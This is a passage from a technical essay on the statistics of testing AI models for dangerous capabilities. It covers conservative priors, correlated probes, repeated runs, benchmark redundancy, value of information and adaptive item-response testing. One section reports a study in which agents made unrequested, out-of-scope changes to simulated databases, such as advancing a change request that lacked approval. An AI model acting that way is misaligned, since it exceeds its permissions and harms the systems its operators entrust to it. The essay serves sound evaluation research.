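That fixed level is low. The theorem guarantees only an error of one part in 10,000 in at least one sample in 10,000, and Mossel and Ohannessian did not seriously try to improve these figures. Favaro and Naulet (2023) prove a much stronger result in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*. For any estimator, any sample size and any relative error below 100%, some distribution makes the estimator miss by more than that error with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

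The relative error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks as the sample grows if there are a great many rare kinds, so that their probabilities fall slowly (a heavy tail), but not if each kind is half as probable as the one before. Favaro and Naulet show that even with a heavy tail, one can't determine how large a sample is enough without assuming more about the tail's shape. An evaluator who wants to assign a small probability to unlisted attack methods therefore has to assume something about how quickly attackers run out of new ideas.

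### The worst prior an evaluator can't rule out

Most evaluators could not defend a complete prior over success rates, but they might be able to defend one or two statements about it. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, uses only those statements. Its result is the worst answer given by any prior consistent with them.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) set out an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They were partly responding to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts could not agree that its safety software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. Nobody had clearly stated how confident they were in either figure. The bad outcome here is a software failure, which corresponds to a model succeeding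 on a capability probe.

Suppose an evaluator will say only that they are 90% confident that the success rate is at most 1 in 2,000. Before any testing, the worst prior consistent with that statement puts 90% of its probability at exactly 1 in 2,000 and the other 10% at a rate of 100%, so the chance of success on the first probe is just over 10%. A single clean probe rules out a rate of 100%. As clean results accumulate, the worst-case rate for that 10% keeps falling, and after 50 clean probes it is about 2%.

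The worst-case forecast for the next probe is 0.13% after 50 clean probes and 0.054% after 1,000. It never falls below 0.05%, because the evaluator's assertions don't rule out a rate of exactly 1 in 2,000. But the 0.13% forecast is much lower than the 1.9% that the uniform prior gives after 50 clean probes. The method is conservative only relative to what the evaluator asserts, and 90% confidence in a rate this low is a strong assertion.

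The evaluator can get below that floor by assigning some probability to the capability being absent. Suppose they assign 50% to absence, 40% to rates above zero but no higher than 1 in 2,000, and 10% to higher rates. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 50 clean probes then raise the probability of absence to 54%.

The prior above is the worst one for forecasting the next result, but a different prior gives the worst case for belief that the capability is absent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the formula for that prior, which puts each share of the probability at the lowest rate the evaluator's statements allow. Fifty clean probes then raise belief in absence from 50% to only 50.1%, because a capability that almost never shows itself looks the same as an absent one.

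Zhao, Salako and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives an overly optimistic result. An evaluator therefore needs to choose a claim before looking for the worst prior.

This caution can require many more tests. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 runs will also be clean. Salako and Muhammad then considered an assessor who accepts only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of rates: below one in a million, from one in a million to one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. This assessor needs 46,861 clean tests to reach the same conclusion.

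Strong prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues asked how far a driverless car must travel without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. A standard calculation without a prior gives 275 million miles. The distance falls to 69 million miles for someone already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer, but rises to 476 million for someone only 10% confident of that.

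The method doesn't supply the 90% or the 50%, and both are harder to justify for a language model than for a reactor's safety software. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) covers programs simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that they might never fail in a given environment. Engineers can support the belief that such a program won't fail by keeping its design simple and proving its code correct. Evaluators have no comparable proof that a large language model lacks an ability.

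### Earlier models as a prior

Evaluators rely on what earlier models could do, general trends and expert opinion. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it judged that the model was below its next thresholds for biological weapons and for automating AI research. It considered test results and trends during training, consulted outside experts, and surveyed 18 of its staff who used the model heavily. None of the 18 thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. They all worked for the same company and used the same product, so their answers amount to far fewer than 18 independent observations.

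One outside reviewer agreed with the verdicts but would have been much less sure from the published system card alone. The reviewer agreed in large part because Opus 4.5 was probably not a large increase in scale, and so was probably not very different from its predecessors. The reviewer also relied on separate estimates of how long a task AI models can complete, and on impressions that were hard to put into writing.

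This argument is reasonable because most new models resemble the last one, but it depends on facts about training that outsiders often lack. Another reader replied that Opus 4.5 might have had much more reinforcement learning than earlier Opus models, so it could have differed from them even at a similar size.

A new model can also perform much like its predecessors on one measure but not on another. Across Anthropic's biology tasks, Opus 4.5 did as well as earlier models or slightly better. But in a trial where experts worked with the model, it was meaningfully more helpful than its predecessors. Participants scored much higher and made fewer critical errors, though their plans still contained errors that would have caused the plans to fail. Someone forecasting the trial results from the task scores would have expected little change.

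Reliability engineers have calculated how much an old version's record reduces the testing a new version needs. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues' example, the first version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe than the first, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs 170 million.

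At 80%, a longer clean record for the old version eventually raises the requirement. Under the worst prior, the remaining 20% is the probability that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is not safe enough. The more miles the old version drives without a fatality, the better its record fits that case.

The benefit of evidence from earlier conditions can also level off. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car moving from winter to summer driving. If we are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand clean winter tests provide about as much evidence about summer driving as 120 clean summer tests, and further winter tests add less and less.

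These calculations are too optimistic for AI models. A car maker can hope that an update is no more dangerous than the old version, but AI developers train new models to be more capable, so the evaluator has to argue that the increase is too small to matter. Sometimes it isn't small. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved more than twice as many of Irregular's hacking challenges as the previous model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a user's review of Anthropic's next generation of models, describes a "step change" in how useful they were for editing and programming. This is one person's experience and doesn't concern dangerous tasks, but such a change has a low probability under a continuity prior.

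Extrapolating a trend has the same weakness. Zhao, Salako and colleagues object to judging a self-driving car's safety from the falling rate at which human drivers have to take over. The forecast is needed just after the latest update, but if that update broke the trend, the forecast won't reflect the break until something goes wrong.

An evaluator's prior can include the possibility that a new model is a jump from the last one. Suppose the new model has a 4% chance of having the capability if it is an ordinary step and a 50% chance if it is a jump. The table shows the chance that the capability is present before and after 50 clean probes, under the same two assumptions about visibility.

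| Chance of a jump | Before the probes | After 50 clean, if a present capability has a uniform rate | After 50 clean, if its rate follows Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 15.5% | 0.4% | 10.4% |

The probes largely establish whether the model has the capability if it would be easy to see, so a mistaken belief in continuity does little harm. If the capability would usually stay hidden, the probes barely help, and the evaluator's conclusion depends mostly on how likely they thought a jump was before testing. Fifty more clean probes of the same kind would lower the 10.4% only to 9.8%, so the evaluator would do better to find out how the new model's training differed or to look for probes that would reveal the capability.

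## How much does a probe add when it resembles earlier ones?

Evaluators often write one task and then vary it, for instance by changing the target's name or the wording of the request. A model that fails one version will probably fail most of the others, so each extra version adds less information than an unrelated task would. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and their correction for it shows how much information is lost when probes are related.

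### The design effect

Suppose a battery has $n$ probes in families of $m$, and the evaluator takes the share of successes as the score. Each result has variance $\sigma^2=p(1-p)$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two results in the same family. It is 0 if one result is no help in predicting the other, and 1 if the two always agree. The number of successes in one family then has variance

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

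Independent probes would give only the first term. The second adds a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs. If the $n/m$ families are independent of one another, their variances add up, and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the score:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The bracketed term is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

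If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect would be 1.9, so the prompts would provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur uses this family size and correlation as an illustration, not as a measurement of AdvBench.

If all the probes belong to one family, $n$ equals $m$ and the effective sample size is $m/[1+(m-1)\rho]$, which approaches $1/\rho$ as $m$ grows. At a correlation of 0.1, a family of any size therefore counts for fewer than ten independent probes. The second probe adds 0.82 to the effective sample size, the eleventh adds 0.24 and the 101st adds less than 0.01.

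*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) starts with the effective sample size $n_0$ that an evaluator wants and calculates the number of observations needed to reach it. For a single family of probes with correlation $\rho$, that number is $n_0(1-\rho)/(1-n_0\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.1, reaching an effective size of 5 takes 9 probes, reaching 9 takes 81, and reaching 9.9 takes 891.

### What this does to a clean result

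The design effect describes the variance of a score. Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the formula for a clean result is only a rough shortcut, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. This model draws each family's success rate from a beta distribution. The table applies it to 520 probes with a correlation of 0.1 and an average success rate of 1%.

| How the 520 probes are grouped | Effective sample size | Chance of a clean result |
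|---|---|---|
| 520 unrelated probes | 520 | 0.5% |
| 52 families of 10 | 274 | 2.6% |
| 10 families of 52 | 85 | 17% |
| 1 family of 520 | 9.8 | 69% |

For families of ten, the shortcut would have given 6.4% instead of 2.6%. The 2.6% figure also depends on assuming a beta distribution. If instead all ten results agreed in a tenth of the families and were independent in the rest, the correlation would still be 0.1, but the chance of a clean result would be 0.9%.

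*The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that a dataset's effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. In one collection of documents, about 1,000 rows counted as 217 independent rows for estimating the median score, but as 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. The effective size depends on how strongly rows from the same document tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff, and that correlation was 0.135 at the median and 0.027 at the 95th percentile. An evaluator who grades probes on a scale and then raises the pass mark may therefore change the effective sample size. Even if it increases, rare successes can be hard to measure because the error can still be large relative to a small rate.

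When families differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* describes the average family size as a reasonable substitute for $m$. Noonan shows that using the average understates the variance when the correlation is positive, and that the right value is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the number of probes.

Suppose half of the 520 probes come from one template and the rest from 26 families of ten. Using the average family size of 19 gives an effective sample size of about 184, but Noonan's formula gives 36. The evaluator would get a more precise score by dropping the large family, because the other 260 probes alone have an effective sample size of 137. Keeping the large family but giving it less weight would be better still.

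### How strong the correlations are

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests, with and without an allowance for related questions. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the first standard error to the second.

| Test | Questions | Families | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |
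| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 | 3.5 | about 700 |
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 9.3 | about 1,000 |

MGSM includes each math problem in ten languages. The ten versions together provide less information than three separate problems would, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions. DROP has nearly four times as many questions as MGSM but doesn't provide much more information.

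*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule averages 0.896. The design effect is about 40, so the whole test is only as informative as roughly 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation raises the margin of error for a model that scores 75% from 1.2 points to 7.5. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found almost no such effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, because users there rarely send the same prompt.

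Evaluators can't assume any of these values for a new battery, and a clean result gives them no way to estimate one.

### Repeat a probe or add a new one?

Repeating a probe is the most extreme way to make a family. Suppose an evaluator runs $n$ probes $T$ times each. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average score as

$$\text{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

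Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between probes and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance within them. If the total number of runs, $nT$, is fixed, then so is the second term, and the evaluator can reduce the first term only by using more probes.

If the variance between probes is five times the variance within them and there are 400 runs in total, running 100 probes four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten probes 40 times each. Running 400 probes once each would lower the standard error by a further 47%.

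The correlation between two runs of the same probe is $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, and repeats follow the same design-effect formula with $T$ in place of $m$. If $\rho$ is this correlation, repeating one probe can never count as more than $1/\rho$ separate probes. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their models 64 times per question. On FRAMES, a test of finding and combining documents, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.71, so unlimited repeats of one question would count as at most two separate questions. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test for AI assistants that use tools, GPT-4o with web search had a correlation of 0.30, so unlimited repeats would count as about 3.3 questions.

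New probes usually cost more than repeats because someone has to write and check them. If creating a probe costs as much as $c$ runs, running each probe about $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2}$ times gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget. For $c = 20$, that is about three runs per probe at a correlation of 0.7 and seven at 0.3.

Evaluators also need to repeat some probes to estimate how precise the score is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task would agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but an evaluator can't tell from one run per task that they would agree. With a budget of 1,100 runs, Cheng and colleagues ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, and used the number of disagreements to set the margin of error. In 15 of 16 model configurations,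 this gave narrower intervals on average than picking 1,100 runs at random from all 4,400. The median reduction was 30.6%.

Published results don't always distinguish probes from repeats. Kaur describes a test in which Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful one. For one of those four, about half of the responses were harmful. A reader can't work out from this how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

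### When a single run misses the danger

An evaluator may care less about the average than about whether a model ever does something harmful. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, August 2026) measured how often a single run misses damage that a model sometimes causes.

Khurdi gave nine models 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems, for a total of 2,128 runs. Each run started from a fresh copy of a database. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state and marked any change outside the task's scope as damage, with no language model involved in the grading. In the task that Khurdi repeated most, the model was asked to reopen an incident and advance a change request, but the request lacked a required approval, so the right response was to reopen the incident and stop.

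Every model family did damage on this task at least once, but no model did damage on every run of any task. Among the model-task combinations that ever produced damage, a single run would show no damage 80% of the time for the four models used to develop the test (13 combinations). For three models that Khurdi had held back, a single run would show no damage 57.5% of the time, based on only five combinations.

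Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would miss it 84% of the time. At that rate, an auditor needs about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only five damaging runs. The 95% interval for the damage rate is 5.3% to 32.8%, so the auditor could need as many as about 55 runs or as few as 8.

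Khurdi designed most of the tasks to produce intermittent damage, so the results don't show how common such damage is in ordinary use. The five combinations from the held-back models are also too few to rule out tasks that produce damage every time. Even if 45% of such combinations always produced damage, all five would be intermittent about one time in 20.

The study gives good reason not to run a fixed set of tasks only once, but it doesn't show that repeats are better than new tasks. Suppose one task in 20 produces damage on 5 runs in 32, and the others never do. If an evaluator draws 20 tasks at random and runs each 18 times, there is a 38% chance that all 360 runs will finish without damage, mostly because the evaluator may not draw a damaging task. Drawing 360 tasks and running each once reduces that chance to 6%. Repeats make more sense when new tasks are scarce or when the evaluator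 is worried about one particular task.

### Borrowing strength between families

The design effect corrects the margin of error on an overall score. An evaluator may also want an estimate for each family, including families with only a few probes. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe the UK AI Security Institute's framework for this, HiBayES, which is short for hierarchical Bayesian modelling of evaluation statistics.

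HiBayES arranges results in levels. Repeated runs belong to a question, questions to a subdomain such as one coding benchmark, and subdomains to a domain such as coding, with a separate set of levels for each model. In a simple version with one level of families, the log-odds of success in family $j$ come from a shared distribution:

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}=\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j\sim\text{Normal}(\mu,\tau^2)$$

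We put a prior on the average $\mu$ and the spread $\tau$, then estimate both from the data together with the family rates. This pulls each family's estimate towards the average, most strongly for families with few results. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or borrowing strength.

The hierarchical beta prior used earlier for the fifth family of probes has the same effect and makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose the average success rate across families is 10% and the similarity setting $s$ is 10. The estimated rate is then 6.7% for a family with no successes in 5 probes and 1.7% for a family with none in 50.

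In one analysis, Luettgau and colleagues tested four models on GAIA's 165 tasks, running two of the models at several levels of reasoning effort. They aimed for ten runs per task and model, and collected 11,650 results. Models solved most tasks either every time or never. A beta-binomial version of HiBayES, which gives each task its own success rate, predicted the results better than a binomial version. More reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but had no clear effect on hard ones.

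Repeats add little on all-or-nothing tasks like these, but Khurdi's tasks needed many runs. An evaluator can first repeat a small random sample of the battery to find out whether more repeats would help.

Borrowing strength can mislead if the prior makes families too similar. In a simpler analysis, Luettgau and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions right, a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. Their prior for the spread between domains had a scale of only 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. They had 8,025 questions, enough data to outweigh the prior. Five clean probes in a new family would not outweigh it, so the estimate for that family would stay close to the average of the others. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting it to any data.

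### Redundancy between benchmarks

Whole benchmarks can also resemble one another. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, a paper from March, measure this with effective dimensionality. They put the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and subtract each row's average so that easy and hard tasks don't dominate. They then split the remaining variation into uncorrelated patterns. If pattern $i$ accounts for a share $\lambda_i$ of the variation, the effective dimensionality is

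$$\text{ED}=\frac{1}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The effective number of patterns in a set of six scores ranges from 1, when a single pattern explains all the variation, to 6, when six patterns are equally important. For the six benchmark scores on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, it was 1.7 across 4,576 models, and one pattern accounted for 76% of the variation. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.96.

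The number of topics in a benchmark is a poor guide to its effective dimensionality. The effective dimensionality was 1.5 for a function-calling test with 20 categories, but 29 for BigCodeBench, which covers only practical coding. Sha and Zhao treat these figures as upper bounds, and found only eight or nine patterns in BigCodeBench that were stronger than chance would produce.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in September with 54 benchmarks for AI agents, in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models, each with two sets of supporting software, making 16 configurations. They then picked benchmarks one at a time, looking for those that ranked the configurations differently from the ones already picked. After 12 picks, each of the other 42 benchmarks had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12.

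Tasks within a benchmark were just as redundant. The ranking of configurations on three well-chosen tasks had an average correlation of 0.92 with the ranking on the full benchmark. The correlation was only 0.75 for CyberGym, a security benchmark with more varied tasks.

A correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other. Each leftover benchmark also had 12 chances to match a chosen one, and with only eight distinct models, some of the matches could be luck.

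### Similar rankings don't mean shared misses

These studies compare models, but an evaluator looking for a dangerous capability usually has one model to judge. Two benchmarks may rank models alike because stronger models do better at almost everything, so similar rankings don't show that both benchmarks would miss the same danger in a particular model.

Suppose weak models succeed on 1% of the probes in each of two benchmarks and strong models succeed on 50%, so the benchmarks rank the models identically. An evaluator gives a strong model one probe from each. Both probes will miss the capability 25% of the time if the misses are independent, and 50% of the time if they always coincide. The rankings are the same in either case, so the evaluator can't tell from them how much the second probe adds.

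Two benchmarks that rank models differently may still miss the same capability because both lack a software tool that the dangerous task requires. A task that every model fails has no effect in Sha and Zhao's method, because subtracting the row's average leaves only zeros. Many probes for dangerous capabilities produce this pattern. To measure shared misses directly, an evaluator would have to run both probes on positive controls, under several kinds of elicitation, and count how often both fail.

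Correlations between benchmarks are also unstable when they are calculated from few models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, and AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

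The first figure could easily be due to chance. For two unrelated rankings of seven models, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.41. When groups of seven were drawn at random from the 18 models, a quarter of them gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the estimate from all 18 models was unstable, partly because several came from the same developer. Leaving out one developer at a time gave estimates from −0.22 to +0.39.

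*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also found that safety benchmarks often disagree. About 59% of the random variation in its results came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another. That percentage is uncertain because the paper tested few models, but the disagreement is still a reason not to drop a safety benchmark just because capability benchmarks tend to agree.

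## Which probe should be run next?

A probe can be very informative and still not be worth running, because nobody would act differently on the result. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 against its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the matching safeguards were already in place, so more probes for that threshold would have changed little. Decision theory measures a probe by its value of information, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if someone made the best use of it. For a choice between actions $a$ with loss $L$, and a probe with result $r$, it is

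$$V=\min_a E[L(a)]-E\left[\min_a E[L(a)\mid r]\right]$$

The value of a probe, $V$, is the expected loss from the best action available now, minus the expected loss if the evaluator can see the probe's result before choosing an action. If the same action would be best whatever the result, $V$ is zero. The probe is worth running if $V$ is greater than the cost of running it.

### When a result would change the decision

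Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Applying safeguards removes the danger but carries a loss of 5, while releasing a dangerous model without them carries a loss of 100. The expected loss is 10 without safeguards and 5 with them, so the developer applies them. With these losses, safeguards are the better choice whenever the probability of danger is above 5%.

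Now suppose the developer first runs a probe that detects a dangerous model 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The probe has a 9% chance of finding danger, in which case the developer pays for safeguards. Otherwise, the probability of danger falls to 1.1%, and the developer releases the model without them. The expected loss is 0.45 for safeguards (0.09 × 5) plus 1 for missed dangers (0.01 × 100), or 1.45 in total, which is 3.55 less than without the probe.

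A probe that detects danger only 40% of the time saves nothing, because the probability of danger after a clean result is still 6.25% and the developer applies safeguards either way. But if two such probes have independent misses, clean results from both lower the probability to 3.8%, and together the probes save about 1.1.

| Probes run | Chance of detecting a dangerous model | Probability of danger after a clean result | Saving |
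|---|---|---|---|
| One weak probe | 40% | 6.25% | 0 |
| Two weak probes | 64% | 3.8% | 1.08 |
| Three weak probes | 78% | 2.3% | 2.45 |
| Four weak probes | 87% | 1.4% | 3.27 |
| One strong probe | 90% | 1.1% | 3.55 |
| A perfect probe | 100% | 0% | 4.50 |

The first weak probe adds nothing by itself, and the third adds more than the second. An evaluator who ran each probe only if it was worth running by itself would never run the first one, even if four together were well worth running. The benefit also depends on the probes' misses being independent. If the two weak probes' misses on dangerous models had a correlation above about 0.47, running the pair would have no benefit.

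Weak probes are worth more to a developer who would otherwise release the model without safeguards. If the prior probability of danger is 4%, the expected loss without safeguards is 4, which is less than the safeguards cost. The 40% probe now saves 1.52, because a success would stop the developer from releasing a dangerous model unprotected. This developer therefore needs a probe with a good chance of finding something. A convincing clean result is more useful to a cautious developer, who would otherwise apply safeguards.

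*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies the same rule to companies' trials of AI systems. It recommends a pilot only if the information is worth at least as much as the pilot costs, or if there is a separate reason to run it. It treats the value of perfect information (4.50 in the table) as only an upper limit and considers what the specific experiment could teach.

A result also has to arrive when somebody can act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company whose evaluations produced findings every two weeks for five months, but which updated its production system three times in that period. This suggests that the company was limited more by its capacity to make fixes than by a lack of information, though a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would also explain the pattern.

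### Ability and difficulty on one scale

How often a probe detects a dangerous model depends on how hard the probe is for that model. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each probe a difficulty $b$ and each model an ability $\theta$ on the same scale. The two-parameter version sets the chance of success at

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $a$, the discrimination, controls how sharply the chance rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With $a$ at 1, a model one point above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model three points below it succeeds 4.7% of the time. The simpler Rasch model gives every probe the same discrimination.

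An evaluator who wants to know how well a model multiplies learns little from 7 × 8, because a model of any plausible ability would get it right. A problem far beyond every plausible ability is just as uninformative. Fisher information measures this. It is the square of how fast the chance of success changes with ability, divided by the variance of the result:

$$I=\frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)}=a^2P(1-P)$$

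This is largest when $P$ is 50%, and so when difficulty equals ability. The table sets $a$ to 1.

| Difficulty minus ability | Chance of success | Information | Probes needed to match one at the model's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.007 | 38 |

A probe that is too easy is as uninformative as one that is too hard by the same amount. Information adds up across independent probes, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. An evaluator can reach a standard error of 0.4 with 25 probes at the model's level, but needs 138 if every probe is three points too hard or too easy.

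Many probes for dangerous capabilities have become too easy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight labs and found that the most common biological tests in recent model reports were public benchmarks, all of which had saturated rapidly.

The probe that tells us most about a model's ability isn't always the best one for deciding what to do. Suppose an ordinary model has an ability of 0, a dangerous one has an ability of 3, and the costs are the same as before. Ordinary models now sometimes succeed, so a success no longer proves that a model is dangerous.

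| Difficulty of the probe | Success rate, ordinary model | Success rate, dangerous model | Saving if the prior is 10% | Saving if the prior is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 1.80 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 27% | 88% | 2.16 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 12% | 73% | 1.41 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 50% | 0 | 1.67 |

At 10%, the developer would apply safeguards without any probe, so a probe helps only if the model's failure is reassuring enough to skip them. A dangerous model would fail the hardest probe half the time, so failing that one isn't reassuring enough. At 4%, the developer would add safeguards only if a probe gave reason to, and passing a harder probe is stronger evidence of danger because ordinary models rarely do it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends building tests at the dangerous level and within some margin of it. That suits the developer at 4%, for whom the best of the four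 probes is one point below the dangerous level. At 10%, the best is two points below it, and a probe at the dangerous level doesn't help.

### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each probe based on the results so far. The evaluator estimates the model's ability, runs the remaining probe that is most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) points out that choosing the most informative probe is the same as choosing the one expected to reduce the estimate's variance the most.

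In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on 61 to 94 training snapshots from each of six models. They used the results of 102 other models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six benchmarks. They then checked how well a model's estimated ability on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests similar skills. The table gives the average error in rank positions.

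| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, scored by share correct | Random questions, scored by ability | Adaptive questions, scored by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With ten questions, more of the improvement came from the scoring than from the choice of questions. With 500, adaptive selection made almost no difference to this error, although it still halved the fluctuation in scores from one snapshot to the next. It also avoided faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. On average, 100 random MMLU questions included 0.75 mislabelled ones, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

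The method works less well for a model stronger than all 102. Questions that none of the 102 answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test has no basis for choosing between them. This is a serious limit for dangerous capabilities, because the most worrying probes are often those no earlier model has passed.

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) deal with this by creating new probes when the existing ones don't fit. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, covers four kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests and resisting a user's pressure to change a correct answer. Passing a probe means behaving well, so a model with high ability at refusing is a safe one. Nine reference models attempted each probe 40 times, and the researchers kept those that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. This left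 183 to 416 probes for each behaviour.

A new model first takes an adaptive test made from these probes. If its ability seems to lie outside the range of the nine reference models, a search program combines requests with features that make them harder, looking for probes that the new model passes about half the time. The reference models then attempt the new probes, which places these probes on the existing scale.

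The researchers tested five new models on all four behaviours, and in 7 of the 20 cases the model fell outside the reference range. In the cases inside the range, the adaptive estimate differed from the estimate based on the full set of probes by 0.13 to 0.24 points on average, depending on the behaviour. In the cases outside it, the average difference was 0.38 to 0.74 points for three of the behaviours.

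An adaptive test can also fail to show that a model is out of range. On resisting pressure, the best reference model had an ability of 2.18. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 3.13 on the whole set but only 1.78 on the adaptive test, so an evaluator relying on the adaptive result alone would have seen no need for harder probes. When Wang and colleagues added about 50 new probes, the adaptive estimate rose to 2.35, still well below the 2.96 from all the probes. The new probes helped more in estimating Falcon-H1R-7B's ability to refuse harmful requests, where they brought the adaptive estimate down from 4.91 to 3.12, close to the 3.28 from all the probes.

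Choosing probes adaptively doesn't always work better than choosing them at random. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used Hofmann and colleagues' method on six safety benchmarks and measured how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten models. On AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 risky requests, six adaptively chosen prompts gave a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. The advantage was smaller on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons, where 78 of the 1,273 questions gave 0.90 when chosen adaptively and 0.86 when chosen at random. On SafetyBench, random choice was clearly better at about 3,000 questions, with a correlation of 0.97 compared with 0.82 for adaptive choice.

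### Ranking models and finding rare dangers

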